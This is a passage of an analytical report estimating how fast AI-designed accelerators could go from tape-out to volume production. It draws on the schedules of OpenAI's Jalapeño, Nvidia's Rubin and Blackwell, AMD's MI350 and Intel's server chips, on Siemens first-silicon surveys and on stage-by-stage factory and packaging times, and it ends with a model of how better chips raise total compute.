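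OpenAI plans to deploy the first chips by the end of 2026, but Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* reports that the company expects real volume only in 2027. Shan and colleagues expect output to rise gradually through 2027, with most of it coming late in the year. OpenAI is collecting reliability data with data-centre partners through January, so some of this testing will overlap with early use.

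Production could reach 10,000 accelerators a month, the threshold for volume production, well before the peak. Each rack holds 128 chips and, with its companion rack of ordinary processors, draws about 160 kilowatts. Ten thousand chips would fill 78 racks and draw 12.5 megawatts, an eighth of OpenAI's next goal of 100 megawatts. A gradual ramp could reach that rate in the first half of 2027, 14 to 19 months after tape-out.

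Even counting from the earliest of those dates, manufacture and testing take up a large part of the project. If design took nine months and the work after tape-out took 14, instant design would shorten the project from 23 months to 14. Counting from the first hiring, the project would shrink from 30 months to 14. The work after tape-out is therefore 47 to 61 per cent of the total, well above the 30 per cent in Wang's invented example.

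### What AI contributed to Jalapeño

OpenAI says its models sped up parts of the design and optimisation, but it has published few details. According to Shan and colleagues, the company credits AI with making the matrix engines 10 per cent smaller and the SIMD units, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, 8 per cent smaller. The AI-assisted blocks also used less power and had better timing than the initial versions. Smaller blocks make a chip cheaper or leave room for more computing, but the size reductions do not measure how much time AI saved.

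The evidence is stronger for software. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote many of the kernels, the short programs that carry out a model's main calculations. OpenAI had no kernels for DeepSeek's attention method until it prepared for the benchmark, and Codex then wrote them without help from the kernel engineers. At some settings, throughput more than doubled in less than two weeks. This kind of work affects how soon a chip becomes useful after it returns from the factory.

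How much time OpenAI saved on design depends on how long chip design usually takes and how long its own took. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* puts the usual design time at 18 to 24 months, while HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years from concept to tape-out. Compared with 18 to 24 months, a nine-month design saves 9 to 15 months and a 16-month design saves 2 to 8 months.

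AI may also deserve only part of the credit. Tom's Hardware points out that Broadcom reuses much of its logic from one customer's chip to the next, which would speed up a project even without AI. Shan and colleagues accept that AI sped up the work but also credit generous spending, pragmatic design choices and an unusually able team. Without a similar project done without AI for comparison, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each factor mattered.

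### Dates for Rubin, Blackwell and the MI350

Nvidia's Rubin had two tape-outs, one for the die and one for the package, at least five weeks apart. In August 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the Rubin chips were "in fab", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*. The die must have taped out before then. Shan and colleagues date the package tape-out to October.

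By mid-November, Nvidia had told investors that it had silicon back and had begun bring-up. That was three to seven weeks after the package tape-out, far too soon for wafers started in October, so the dies must have entered the factory some time before the package tape-out. Jalapeño's first silicon arrived about six months after its package tape-out, which suggests that OpenAI handed over the die and package designs at about the same time. Measuring both projects from package tape-out would therefore make Nvidia's factory run look much faster than it was.

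Rubin systems began shipping to customers around late August 2026. The Korean press linked SK hynix's memory shipments to a ramp in September, so Nvidia probably reached 10,000 accelerators a month around then. That is at least 13 months after the die tape-out.

Nvidia has publicly stated most of the later dates for Blackwell, Rubin's predecessor. The company showed the chip in March 2024 and shipped customer samples between May and July. It reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the three months to late January 2025. Even at a deliberately high assumed price of $50,000 per accelerator, that revenue would represent 220,000 units, or more than 70,000 a month.

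AMD's MI350 series moved faster once the company had working chips. In early February 2025, AMD told investors that early silicon was going well and that its main customers would get samples that quarter. Production shipments began in June.

The tape-out dates for Blackwell and the MI350 in the table are estimates. They fall 88 days (priority speed) to 176 days (ordinary speed) before each company first showed or mentioned its silicon.

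| Accelerator | Tape-out | First silicon | First shipment | Volume | Tape-out to volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño | Package: November 2025 | Late May 2026 (inferred) | Planned for late 2026 | First half of 2027 (inferred) | 14 to 19 months |
| Rubin | Die: by August 2025. Package: October 2025 | By November 2025 | Systems: August 2026 | September 2026 (inferred) | At least 13 months from die, about 11 from package |
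| Blackwell | September to December 2023 (inferred) | By March 2024 | Samples: May to July 2024 | November 2024 to January 2025 (inferred) | 11 to 16 months |
| MI350 | August to November 2024 (inferred) | By February 2025 | Production units: June 2025 | Mid-2025 (inferred) | 7 to 10 months |

The last two intervals could be longer, because the chips may have arrived weeks before the companies mentioned them. Tom's Hardware says a complex chip that needs no revision usually takes 9 to 12 months to go from tape-out to production. It adds that a platform such as Rubin takes longer because Nvidia must check that several new chips work together.

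Two trips through the factory and packaging line, one for samples and one for products, take about 11 months at ordinary speed. If the MI350 took seven to ten months, AMD probably paid for priority or started production wafers before it finished testing.

### Why public records favour successes

Companies choose which dates to publish, announcing a tape-out when it reassures investors and describing a development cycle when it was short. OpenAI publicised its nine-month development cycle because it considered that a record. A team that needed three years has little reason to publish its schedule, and cancelled chips have no shipment date to report.

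Chip projects fail even at rich companies. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* reported in 2022 that delays had killed chip projects at Meta and Microsoft. Four years later, Shan and colleagues said the two companies' accelerator programmes had still not got off the ground, though both have since announced or deployed newer chips. An average taken from launched products would leave out the cancelled projects.

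Companies can also make a project look faster by their choice of milestones. They can measure from "initial design" instead of the first hiring, or until a few systems ship instead of until output reaches thousands a month.

This bias matters less for a lower bound than for a forecast. One reliable record of a seven-month interval would prove that seven months is possible, even if many slower projects stayed secret. But such records cannot show how long a typical project takes or how likely the next one is to match the fastest.

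### How often first silicon succeeds

A survey that asks engineers about all their projects avoids some of this bias. The main one comes from Siemens, which sells verification software and has surveyed the industry since 2007. The Wilson Research Group, a market research firm, carries it out. According to the *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* from Siemens, the company wrote the questions for the 2024 survey and analysed the answers from 597 eligible participants. To limit bias, Siemens did not recruit from its account team's customer list.

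The survey counts how many versions of a chip a team made before production. First-silicon success means one version was enough. In 2024, only 14 per cent of projects achieved this, and Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that 75 per cent were behind schedule, up from about two-thirds in earlier years. Both figures exclude FPGA projects.

The next edition, which Siemens published in September 2026, put first-silicon success at 5 per cent.

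| Edition | First-silicon success | Recruitment method, as Siemens now describes it |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32 per cent | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24 per cent | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14.4 per cent | Screened participants from a sample provider |
| 2026 | 5 per cent | Screened participants from a sample provider |

The fall from 24 to 14.4 per cent may be partly due to the new recruitment method. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* states that results from before and after the change are not strictly comparable. The company's accounts of the change also conflict, since its 2024 report described a random sample drawn from industry lists. The fall to 5 per cent is easier to trust because both editions used the same method, although many participants skipped certain questions in 2024.

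The latest sample is also fairly small. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on conventional chips, so five per cent is 16 people. If all 320 answered and were a random sample of the industry, the true rate would probably lie between 3 and 8 per cent. The larger uncertainty is whether the participants represent the industry. Several may also have worked on the same project and described the same failure.

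Accelerators could succeed on first silicon more or less often than the average chip. Many participants in the 2026 survey worked on processor and AI accelerator projects, so failures in other kinds of chip do not fully explain the low rate. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* finds that the decline by 2024 was especially sharp among firms that used to buy chips and now design their own, including operators of the largest data centres. OpenAI belongs to this group. An experienced designer such as Nvidia may do much better. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2022 that Nvidia often took less than a year to test and revise a chip, while Intel took far longer.

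Some of the 95 per cent of first chips that don't count as successes may still be useful. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four revisions. A firm that expects a second version can use the first to test its software and the second to improve performance. If OpenAI sells only the B0 version of Jalapeño, the survey would not count the project as a first-silicon success, even though the A0 version runs large models at the intended speed. Another company might sell A0 instead if it preferred shipping three months earlier to getting 25 per cent better performance per watt.

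The survey therefore gives the share of projects that went into production with first silicon. The lower bound depends on the share that could have, which must be at least as high, but nobody has measured it.

### Which revisions perfect verification would prevent

An AI system that could find every way a design fails to meet its specification would remove logic errors, but it might not prevent faults caused by the behaviour of the silicon, the package or the factory.

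| Cause of revision | Example | Could perfect verification prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | A control circuit follows the wrong rule | Yes |
| Wrong specification | The chip does what its designers asked for, but customers need something else | No, unless somebody notices the mistake before tape-out |
| Hardware and firmware interaction | A power-saving mode interrupts a memory transfer | Mostly, if tests include the real software |
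| Timing or power | A voltage drop slows a signal | Mostly, if the foundry's models are accurate |
| Analogue circuit | A memory link fails on some chips | Partly |
| Yield | Too few dies work, although the design is logically correct | Only if the cause appears in the models |
| Package | Parts expand by different amounts and damage a connection | Only if the cause appears in the models |
| Wear | A connection fails after months of heavy use | Only if engineers already understand that kind of wear |

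Logic errors have consistently been the most common cause of revisions in the Siemens surveys. Schirrmeister attributed 70 per cent of revisions to design errors connected with changes to the specification, including misunderstandings of it. Better verification would catch many of these misunderstandings. Freezing the specification would prevent late changes, but the specification itself could still be wrong.

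Analogue tuning was another common cause, contributing to 41 per cent of revisions in the 2020 survey (Siemens, 2021). Analogue circuits handle continuously varying signals, so small differences in manufacture can affect them more than they affect digital logic. Beica of Rapidus, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mixed Messages Complicate Mixed-Signal*, said that chips with analogue parts typically have first-time success rates 10 to 15 per cent lower than purely digital ones.

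The 41 per cent figure may overstate the problem for AI accelerators. Siemens' *Part 12*, which covers the 2022 edition, found that processes of 7 nanometres or below accounted for only about 16 per cent of the analogue cases. Nearly half of the designs with fewer than a million logic gates needed a revision for analogue reasons. A large accelerator consists mostly of digital logic, but its memory and network links contain analogue circuits. Jalapeño has its network links on a separate chiplet, so a fault there would not require new masks for the main computing die.

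In the 2018 edition of its survey, Siemens found that logic and clocking errors had become less common since 2012, and that first-silicon success had fallen because of slow or fast signal paths, voltage drops and analogue problems. In a later edition, logic errors were stable or falling while yield and reliability problems were rising, according to eeNews Europe's *Survey shows continued decline in first time right IC design*. Removing every logic error would therefore leave a growing share of the causes of first-silicon failure in place.

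Some failures appear only when correct parts work together. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips that fail under real operating conditions even though their blocks are correct, their formal checks pass and their software starts on an emulator. A better verifier could find more of these faults before tape-out, but a fault that takes hours to appear on a running chip could go undetected through months of emulation.

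Harry Foster, who leads Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, rejects any single explanation for the latest decline in first-silicon success. In the study, he lists firmware, power, clocking, timing, safety and security among the contributors, alongside logic errors. AI tools were already common when success fell to 5 per cent. In the survey, 82.8 per cent of participants said they used AI in verification beyond trials, though only 9 per cent used it broadly across the whole process. Chips were also becoming more complex, and most firms used AI tools for only part of the work, so these figures do not show that the tools failed.

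The published percentages cannot show how many revisions perfect verification would prevent, because one revision often has several causes. For example, if 60 of 100 revisions involve a logic error, 50 involve something else and 10 involve both, removing every logic error would prevent only 50 revisions, because the 10 with both causes would still be needed.

A superhuman designer could also reduce the other causes by leaving wider timing margins, reusing a memory interface that already works on the same process, and adding spare circuits. Jalapeño's designers included ways to switch off defective cores and memory channels, so imperfect chips remain usable. These cautious choices reduce performance somewhat or take up more silicon area, but they make first silicon more likely to be good enough to sell.

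### Blackwell's mask change

Blackwell needed a revision even though its logic worked. In August 2024, Nvidia told investors that it had changed a mask to improve production yield and that the chip needed no functional changes. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that a design flaw had lowered the yield and that Nvidia was entirely to blame. Checking only that the logic matched the specification would not have caught the flaw.

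Nvidia shipped customer samples in the quarter that ended in late July, finished the mask change by late August, and began the production ramp in the quarter that started in late October, at least two months after the change. Two months is too short for new wafers to go through the whole factory and packaging line at ordinary speed. If the ramp began early in that quarter, Nvidia must have had its wafers processed ahead of others or held partly finished wafers that needed only the later layers.

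Low yield might not stop a firm from making its first 10,000 accelerators. Each Nvidia Blackwell has two large dies, so 10,000 of them need 20,000 good dies. Assuming 60 dies per wafer, Nvidia would need about 480 wafers if 70 per cent of the dies work and about 1,670 if only 20 per cent do. Even the larger number is under 2 per cent of Ning and colleagues' estimate of monthly 5-nanometre production. A company that badly needed early chips could pay for the extra wafers and fix the masks later.

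That option would work only if the factory could find the bad dies before packaging. A fault that appeared after assembly would waste the memory stacks as well as the dies, and few companies have memory to spare. Nvidia also wanted to sell hundreds of thousands of units at a profit, so it had good reason to revise the chip.

### Intel's server chips

Intel fared much worse with Ice Lake, a server processor. According to SemiAnalysis, engineers first powered it on in December 2018. Intel launched it 28 months later, in April 2021, after six revisions, and volume followed in the second half of that year. If the revisions came one after another, each took nearly five months on average.

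Ice Lake also used Intel's troubled 10-nanometre process, so manufacturing problems probably caused some of the delay. Its record is weaker evidence for a chip on a mature TSMC process, where the foundry has already solved most of the problems that affect every customer.

Intel first powered on the successor, Sapphire Rapids, in June 2020. By mid-2022, Intel had produced 12 steppings, from A0 to E5, and was still revising the design. SemiAnalysis attributes the repeated revisions mainly to verification and validation problems that Intel did not catch earlier. Intel launched the chip in January 2023, 31 months after the first power-on.

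The 11 revisions after A0 came about two months apart on average. A full trip through a factory at ordinary speed takes longer than that, so Intel must have overlapped some of the work or changed only a few late masks. The revision labels fit this explanation, since only four revisions changed the letter (to B, C, D and E) and the other seven were minor.

Intel's Sapphire Rapids and Nvidia's Blackwell were both delayed after design mistakes. Perfect verification would probably have saved Intel many months. It would have helped Nvidia less, because Blackwell's flaw affected yield, and Nvidia could have avoided the delay only if its models had predicted how the design would behave during manufacturing.

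### The delay each stepping adds

The time for a revision depends on which masks change and whether the firm has kept partly finished wafers. SemiAnalysis puts each revision at a few months, including new masks, another factory run and packaging. The table's estimates of manufacturing time use 120 days for a complete set of layers and 42 days for packaging at ordinary speed, or 60 and 21 days with priority. They assume that engineers find the fault and correct the design instantly.

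| Type of stepping | Ordinary speed | With priority |
|---|---|---|
| New transistors and wiring, starting with new masks | 176 days | 88 days |
| New wiring only, starting with new wafers | 162 days | 81 days |
| New wiring only, using wafers held before the metal layers | 113 days | 57 days |
| Last three metal layers only, using wafers held before those layers | 65 days | 33 days |

In the second row, the only time saved is the wait for the first mask, because the old masks for the transistor layers still work and the factory can start at once. Holding wafers saves much more time. The last row assumes two masks for each of the three metal layers, so the factory has only six mask layers left to process.

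Each revision also needs another round of bring-up. If that takes eight days, the range in the table rises from 33–176 days to about 41–184 days. A second revision adds its own delay unless the firm finds both faults at the same time.

Testing thoroughly before ordering new masks can therefore save time. Suppose engineers find a wiring fault in A0 on the first day and a transistor fault a week later that appears only in the long workload tests. If the firm orders new wiring masks immediately, it may have to replace them a week later. If it waits for the tests to finish, it loses a week but can correct both faults in one stepping. A firm with enough money could send the first fix to the factory at once and replace it if the tests find something worse.

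## The lower bound, stage by stage, against published estimates

If design took no time, a firm working in the usual order at ordinary factory speed could reach volume production about 11 months after freezing the specification. If it paid for priority at every stage and started production wafers at risk, it could do so in just over three months. With no waiting at all, the work would take about seven weeks. Most published estimates are longer, mainly because they include design work.

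### Adding up the stages

| Stage | Current-practice bound | Expedited bound | Physical bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| First mask | 14 days | 7 days | 3 days |
| Wafer processing | 120 days | 60 days | 31 days |
| Packaging and production test | 42 days | 21 days | 9 days |
| Bring-up | 8 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Second wafer run, for production | 120 days | None | None |
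| Packaging and test of the second run | 42 days | None | None |
| Total | 346 days (11.4 months) | 96 days (3.2 months) | 51 days (1.7 months) |

The first column is based mainly on published times for wafers and packaging. The other two are less certain, because the second depends on the assumption that priority halves the time for masks, wafers and packaging, and the third depends on assumed times for individual machines. For example, if the factory moved wafers one at a time instead of in lots of 25, the physical bound would fall from 51 days to 39.

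Bring-up takes eight days in every column because it counts only the time on hardware. The totals exclude the 5 to 21 days that today's design tools would take to run.

The totals run until the first accelerators of the production batch leave the line. The wait from then until the last of the 10,000 depends largely on the number of testers. With 170 testers, it would be about three days.

### Work that adds no time

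The table omits several slow tasks because they run alongside slower ones. The longest is making the rest of the mask set. Adding the two to three months that Silverbrook allows for a full set to the wafer time would overstate the schedule by 7 to 11 weeks. The physical bound assumes a second mask writer, without which the wafers would wait almost nine days for masks.

All three totals also assume that interposers, substrates, test hardware and standard memory arrive on time.

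Qualification takes about 48 days. In the current-practice case, it can start on day 184 and finish on day 232, almost four months before the products are ready. In the expedited case, it finishes 40 days after the accelerators are ready, so the bound rises to 136 days for a company whose customers insist on full test results.

### Starting production at risk

If production wafers wait for bring-up, the firm has to go through the factory and the packaging line twice:

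time = masks + wafers + packaging + bring-up + wafers + packaging

If it starts the production wafers at the same time as the samples, it goes through only once:

time = masks + wafers + packaging + bring-up

The second formula puts bring-up at the end because engineers use the first few packages to choose the voltage and clock speed for the rest.

An at-risk start saves about as much time as priority does. Priority alone would cut the current-practice total from 346 days to 177, and an at-risk start alone would cut it to 184. A firm can take only part of the risk by pausing production at an intermediate point until bring-up is over.

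| Production completed before bring-up ends | Ordinary speed | With priority | What a serious fault wastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 346 days | 177 days | Only the samples |
| Transistor layers | 283 days | 146 days | Part-finished wafers, unless new wiring can fix the fault |
| Whole wafers | 226 days | 117 days | Finished wafers |
| Packaged accelerators | 184 days | 96 days | Wafers, packages and memory |

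The gamble is worthwhile for a given batch if

(1 − p) × days saved × value of a day > p × cost of the scrapped parts

where p is the chance of a fault that makes the parts unsellable. A delay of even three months costs billions of dollars, according to SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon*. At $1 billion for three months, a day is worth about $11 million. Finishing the wafers early saves 60 days with priority, or about $670 million. If the firm needs 480 wafers at an assumed $20,000 each, it risks less than $10 million, so the gamble pays unless a serious fault is almost certain. For a smaller company that loses only $100,000 a day, the same gamble pays only if the chance of a serious fault is below 38 per cent.

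Packaging at risk is harder to justify because it uses up memory. With eight stacks per accelerator, at an assumed $500 per stack, 10,000 accelerators contain $40 million of memory. A large company might accept that cost to save another 21 days, but in the current shortage it might not be able to replace the stacks. The 117-day option may therefore be more realistic than the 96-day one.

A fault would also force the firm to buy new masks, whether or not it had started production at risk. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a full set for a 2-nanometre process costs more than $30 million.

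### The delay from a new stepping

Suppose bring-up reveals a fault in the transistor layers, so the chip needs a completely new mask set. The AI system corrects the design immediately, but the new version must go through every physical stage again.

| Event | Usual order, ordinary speed | At-risk start, with priority |
|---|---|---|
| First packaged samples arrive | Day 176 | Day 88 |
| Bring-up finds the fault | Day 184 | Day 96 |
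| Samples of the new stepping arrive | Day 360 | Day 184 |
| Second bring-up succeeds | Day 368 | Day 192 |
| Production accelerators are ready | Day 530 | Day 192 |

In the expedited case, the firm scraps its first production batch and starts the second at risk too. Each extra full stepping adds 96 days with priority or 184 days at ordinary speed. For n full steppings after the first version, the totals in days are

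at risk, with priority = 96 × (n + 1)

waiting for bring-up, with priority = 96 × (n + 1) + 81

Starting at risk therefore saves 81 days however many steppings the chip needs, provided the firm takes the risk every time. The cost rises with n, because each failed version wastes another production batch.

Wang's formula turns the bound into a forecast by adding each possible delay multiplied by its probability. He warns against counting overlapping delays twice. If engineers find two faults in the same round and fix both in one stepping, the delay is one round, not two. The easiest way to avoid this error is to list outcomes that exclude one another.

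For example, suppose a chip has a 40 per cent chance of needing no revision, a 30 per cent chance of needing new wiring on wafers held before the metal layers, and a 30 per cent chance of needing a full stepping. With priority and another eight days of bring-up, the two revisions add 65 and 96 days:

expected delay = 0.3 × 65 + 0.3 × 96 = 48 days

The expected total is then 144 days instead of 96. At ordinary speed, the revisions add 121 and 184 days, so the expected delay is 92 days and the expected total is 438. Perfect verification that halved both probabilities would cut the expected delay to 24 days in the first case and 46 days at ordinary speed.

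This example allows at most one revision. If every version had a 50 per cent chance of needing another full stepping, the average number of versions would be 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, and the expected total with priority would be 192 days.

The real probabilities are uncertain. Only 5 per cent of projects in the latest Siemens survey went into production with first silicon. If the other 95 per cent each needed one full stepping, the expected total with priority would be 187 days. This figure is rough because many revisions change only a few masks and some chips need several revisions.

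### What moves the total most

The next table changes one input at a time. Its five-week bring-up time comes from Benson (2025), who reports that Rebel-Quad, an accelerator from the South Korean chip company Rebellions, reached full bring-up and ran a live demonstration five weeks after first silicon arrived. Benson credits Synopsys's design and emulation tools, which let engineers develop hardware and software together before the chip existed.

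| Change | Effect on the 346-day total | Effect on the 96-day total |
|---|---|---|
| One full stepping | +184 days | +96 days |
| At-risk start | −162 days | +81 days without it |
| Priority for wafers only | −120 days | +60 days without it |
| Priority for packaging only | −42 days | +21 days without it |
| Memory ordered only at tape-out | +37 days | +107 days |
| Bring-up in five weeks instead of eight days | +27 days | +27 days |
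| Running today's design tools | +5 to 21 days | +5 to 21 days |
| Priority for masks only | −7 days | +7 days without it |

A full stepping has the greatest effect on the ordinary schedule. On the expedited schedule, late memory is even worse, because the other parts arrive much earlier and wait longer.

Wafer processing is the longest stage in every column, taking 240 of the 346 days in the current-practice bound and 60 of the 96 in the expedited one. Its duration is uncertain. At 1 to 1.75 days per layer, an ordinary run takes 80 to 140 days, so the current-practice total ranges from 266 to 386 days.

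In theory, slightly faster machines could shorten the wait considerably. Wang cites an industry analysis that links AI in factory operations to a 3 to 5 per cent rise in equipment throughput in some applications. In the simplest queueing model, if a machine that is busy 90 per cent of the time became 5 per cent faster and the factory started no extra wafers, the average wait would fall from nine times the processing time to six. A foundry with a long list of customers would probably use the gain to start more wafers, which would bring the queue back.

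Order size matters little at 10,000 accelerators but a great deal at a million. If 10,000 accelerators need 480 wafers, a million need 48,000, about half of the monthly 5-nanometre output that Ning and colleagues estimate. A firm with a tenth of that output would need five months just to start all the wafers.

### Published estimates of the whole path

The published estimates cover different parts of the path from specification to volume production. One of the most optimistic comes from Chen (2026), an engineer at the chip company Tenstorrent, who predicts in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* that many advanced chip projects will shrink to between six and nine months.

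| Estimate | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues, fabrication and packaging only | Layout reaches the foundry | Packaged chips | 26 weeks at 5 nm | Model using published industry figures |
| Negele | Tape-out | Mass production | Shorter than today | Analysis of each process step |
| *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* | Project start | Chips installed in a data centre | 18 to 24 months | Author's account of typical projects |
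| *Design Conductor* | Project start | Product on the market | 18 to 36 months | Presented as common knowledge |
| Krishna and colleagues | Project start | Tape-out | 18 to 36 months | No derivation given |
| Wang, most favourable case | Project start | Qualified chip | Half the former time | Invented shares and speed-ups |
| Chen | Not defined | Not defined | 6 to 9 months | Forecast from experience |

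Ning and colleagues built the most explicit model:

time to market = design + tape-out work + fabrication + packaging

Instant design removes the model's first two terms. For a small order at 5 nanometres, with no queue to enter the factory, the other two are 20 weeks and 6 weeks, or 182 days in total. The current-practice bound for the same two stages is 162 days, and the 20-day difference is all in wafer processing. The model has no separate term for mask-making, and it excludes bring-up and any second run.

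Ning and colleagues say outsiders cannot verify the model's absolute times, because chip companies keep the relevant figures secret. They therefore use it mainly to compare designs, and they test how the results change when the inputs vary by 10 or 25 per cent.

They compared how quickly 10 million of Apple's A11 phone processors could be remade on different processes, and found that a 28-nanometre process would be faster than any newer one. Part of the reason is that tape-out work grows exponentially on newer processes. Instant design would remove that disadvantage, but older processes would still save time in the factory. In the model, wafers take 12 weeks at 28 nanometres and 20 at 5, so using an older process could save up to eight weeks per run, though the chip would perform much worse.

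Negele measures the same interval as the three bounds and concludes that firms could shorten it by spending more. The calculation here supports that conclusion, since the whole reduction from 346 days to 96 comes from priority and at-risk starts.

Negele calls this interval new product introduction, a term that other companies use differently. Meta applies it to everything from the first concept of its data-centre hardware until mass production begins, according to @Scale (2025), the site of Meta's engineering conference. Times quoted for "new product introduction" could therefore differ widely because they cover different intervals.

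### How much of the disagreement is about endpoints

The two papers on Design Conductor both give a range of 18 to 36 months for a leading-edge chip, but the range ends when the chip reaches the market in the first paper and at tape-out in the second. If it ends at the market and manufacture takes the usual 346 days, design takes roughly 7 to 25 months. If it ends at tape-out, the whole project takes 29 to 47 months. The choice of endpoint changes the total by 11 months, more than the difference between the current-practice and expedited bounds. OpenAI's nine months for Jalapeño also ended at tape-out, which is in effect where the bounds begin.

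Jeffrey Dean of Google gave the older figure of 18 to 24 months in 2019. It covers the time until the chips are working in a data centre, so it includes manufacture. Subtracting 346 days leaves about 7 to 13 months for design and installation. Google's chips at the time probably had fewer mask layers and spent less time in the factory, which would leave somewhat more time for design. Dean also wrote that such chips must last at least three years to be worth building, so their architects have to predict what AI models will need two to five years ahead. With instant design and an expedited schedule, they would not have to predict as far ahead, although each chip would still have to remain useful for years.

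Wang's scenarios need more care, because his best case only halves the time for a chip. He divides the old project into five parts and assumes a speed-up for each.

| Part of the project | Share of the old time | Speed-up in the best case | Time left, as a share of the old total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and RTL | 15% | 8 times | 1.9% |
| Verification and debugging | 35% | 4 times | 8.8% |
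| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.75 times | 11.4% |
| Manufacture, packaging and production test | 20% | 1.1 times | 18.2% |
| Functional testing and qualification | 10% | 1.5 times | 6.7% |
| Extra work to manage evidence and approvals | None | None | 3.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 49.9% |

The first three parts are design work, and they still take 22 per cent of the old time. If they took no time, the total would fall from half the old time to about 28 per cent of it. The halving therefore reflects how much Wang expects design tools to improve by about 2031. His middle scenario saves 32 per cent of the time and his conservative one saves 14 per cent.

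Wang's endpoint is a qualified chip, which needs only one trip through the factory. At ordinary speed, masks, wafers, packaging and stress tests take about 224 days. If that is 30 per cent of a project, as he assumes, the whole project takes about two years, which is well within the usual range. His invented shares are therefore plausible for that endpoint, but they understate the share of physical work in a project that continues to volume production.

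Wang's estimates and the expedited bound differ more on manufacturing. Even his best case shortens manufacturing time by only 9 per cent, whereas the expedited bound assumes that priority halves it. Both could be right, because Wang describes gains from better tools on an ordinary project, while the expedited bound applies to one customer that pays to move ahead of the others.

Chen's forecast of six to nine months is 183 to 274 days, well short of the 346 days for the usual sequence. To reach volume production that quickly, a project would need priority, an at-risk start or both, even if its design took no time. Chen lists reliable manufacturing capacity among the things that chip companies will compete over. If the forecast runs only to first silicon, it is much easier to meet, since ordinary manufacture would take 176 days and leave up to three months for design.

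He also expects test-chip turnaround to fall from months towards days. That is hard to believe for new wafers on a leading-edge process, which would take 31 days even if a full lot never waited. At the same rate per layer, a simple test chip with 25 mask layers could take about 10 days, but only if the factory processed it without any waiting.

Most of the spread between 26 weeks and 36 months therefore comes from what each estimate includes. Extending the figures from Ning and colleagues to volume production, by adding masks, bring-up and a second run, gives a total of 386 days, only 40 more than the current-practice bound. The larger disagreements are about how far money can speed up a factory and how soon AI will speed up design.

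### The bounds and the record

The schedules of recent accelerators fit the bounds fairly well once we account for revisions and slower bring-up. AMD's MI350 probably took 7 to 10 months from tape-out to volume, less than the current-practice bound of 11.4 months.

Two simple schedules come close to the MI350's seven months:

- priority, production after bring-up, and five weeks of bring-up: 177 + 27 = 204 days
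- ordinary speed, an at-risk start, and five weeks of bring-up: 184 + 27 = 211 days

The public dates cannot show which of these AMD used, if either. It could also have paid for priority at some stages and started only part of its production early.

Jalapeño should take 14 to 19 months, according to the dates OpenAI and others have given. The usual sequence with one full stepping takes 530 days, or just over 17 months, which is within that range. The match may be partly a coincidence, because OpenAI overlapped some of the work on its two steppings and plans a gradual deployment.

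Nvidia's Rubin took at least 13 months from its die tape-out, at least a month and a half longer than the current-practice bound. Rubin is part of a platform, and Tom's Hardware quotes Nvidia's finance chief listing six kinds of chip that were in the factory together, including processors and network switches. A complete system can't be finished until all six are ready. If each had a 70 per cent chance of needing no revision, independently of the others, the chance that none would need one would be 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. Late changes to Rubin's HBM4 memory could also explain part of the gap.

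By the formula for repeated steppings, Intel's Ice Lake would have reached volume production about 42 months after first power-on if all six revisions had been full ones, made one after another at ordinary speed. SemiAnalysis's dates put the actual interval at 31 to 36 months, so Intel probably overlapped some revisions or changed only a few masks in others. SemiAnalysis also estimates that Intel began preparing the chip's masks in early 2018, most of a year before it first powered on a sample. That interval is much longer than the 176 days assumed here, as one would expect when Intel was having trouble with the manufacturing process.

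The fastest accelerator on public record took at least twice the expedited bound of 96 days, for good commercial reasons. Firms want high yields before they make hundreds of thousands of chips, their customers expect finished stress tests, and human engineers need weeks for bring-up. To reach the bound, a firm would also have to get priority for the same chip from its mask shop, foundry and packaging plant, and have the memory ready. Each of these is possible with today's equipment, but nobody has publicly shown all of them together on one accelerator.

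## How soon AI-designed accelerators could follow a capability jump in software

If AI systems suddenly became able to design accelerators three times better than today's, the new chips could be running in data centres roughly 4 to 14 months later. If the whole industry switched to them, total computing power six months after that would be about 1.7 times what it would have been without them. That gain would equal about seven months of research at recent rates of software progress, or about three weeks if software were improving ten times as fast.

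### How a better chip raises total compute

New chips join a stock that the industry has built up over several years, so even a much better design raises the total gradually. Let S be the computing power of all chips at month L, when factories switch their whole output to the new design. With the old design, the stock would have grown at a rate g, reaching S × e^(gm) after another m months. Chips made during those m months would have contributed S × (e^(gm) − 1). If the new output is k times better, the total becomes

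S + k × S × (e^(gm) − 1)

Dividing this by S × e^(gm) gives

compute relative to the old design = 1 + (k − 1)(1 − e^(−gm))

The last bracket is the share of the ordinary stock that is less than m months old. A faster-growing industry has a younger stock, so a better design takes over sooner.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips and models, estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019. That means a doubling every ten months, so g is 0.693 ÷ 10 = 0.0693 a month. After six months, e^(−0.416) is 0.66, which leaves 34 per cent of the stock less than six months old. For a chip three times better, the result is

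1 + 2 × 0.34 = 1.68

With k = 3, total compute reaches twice its ordinary level after exactly one doubling time, which is ten months here. It approaches three times that level only as the old chips become a tiny share of the total.

### The growth rate in late 2026

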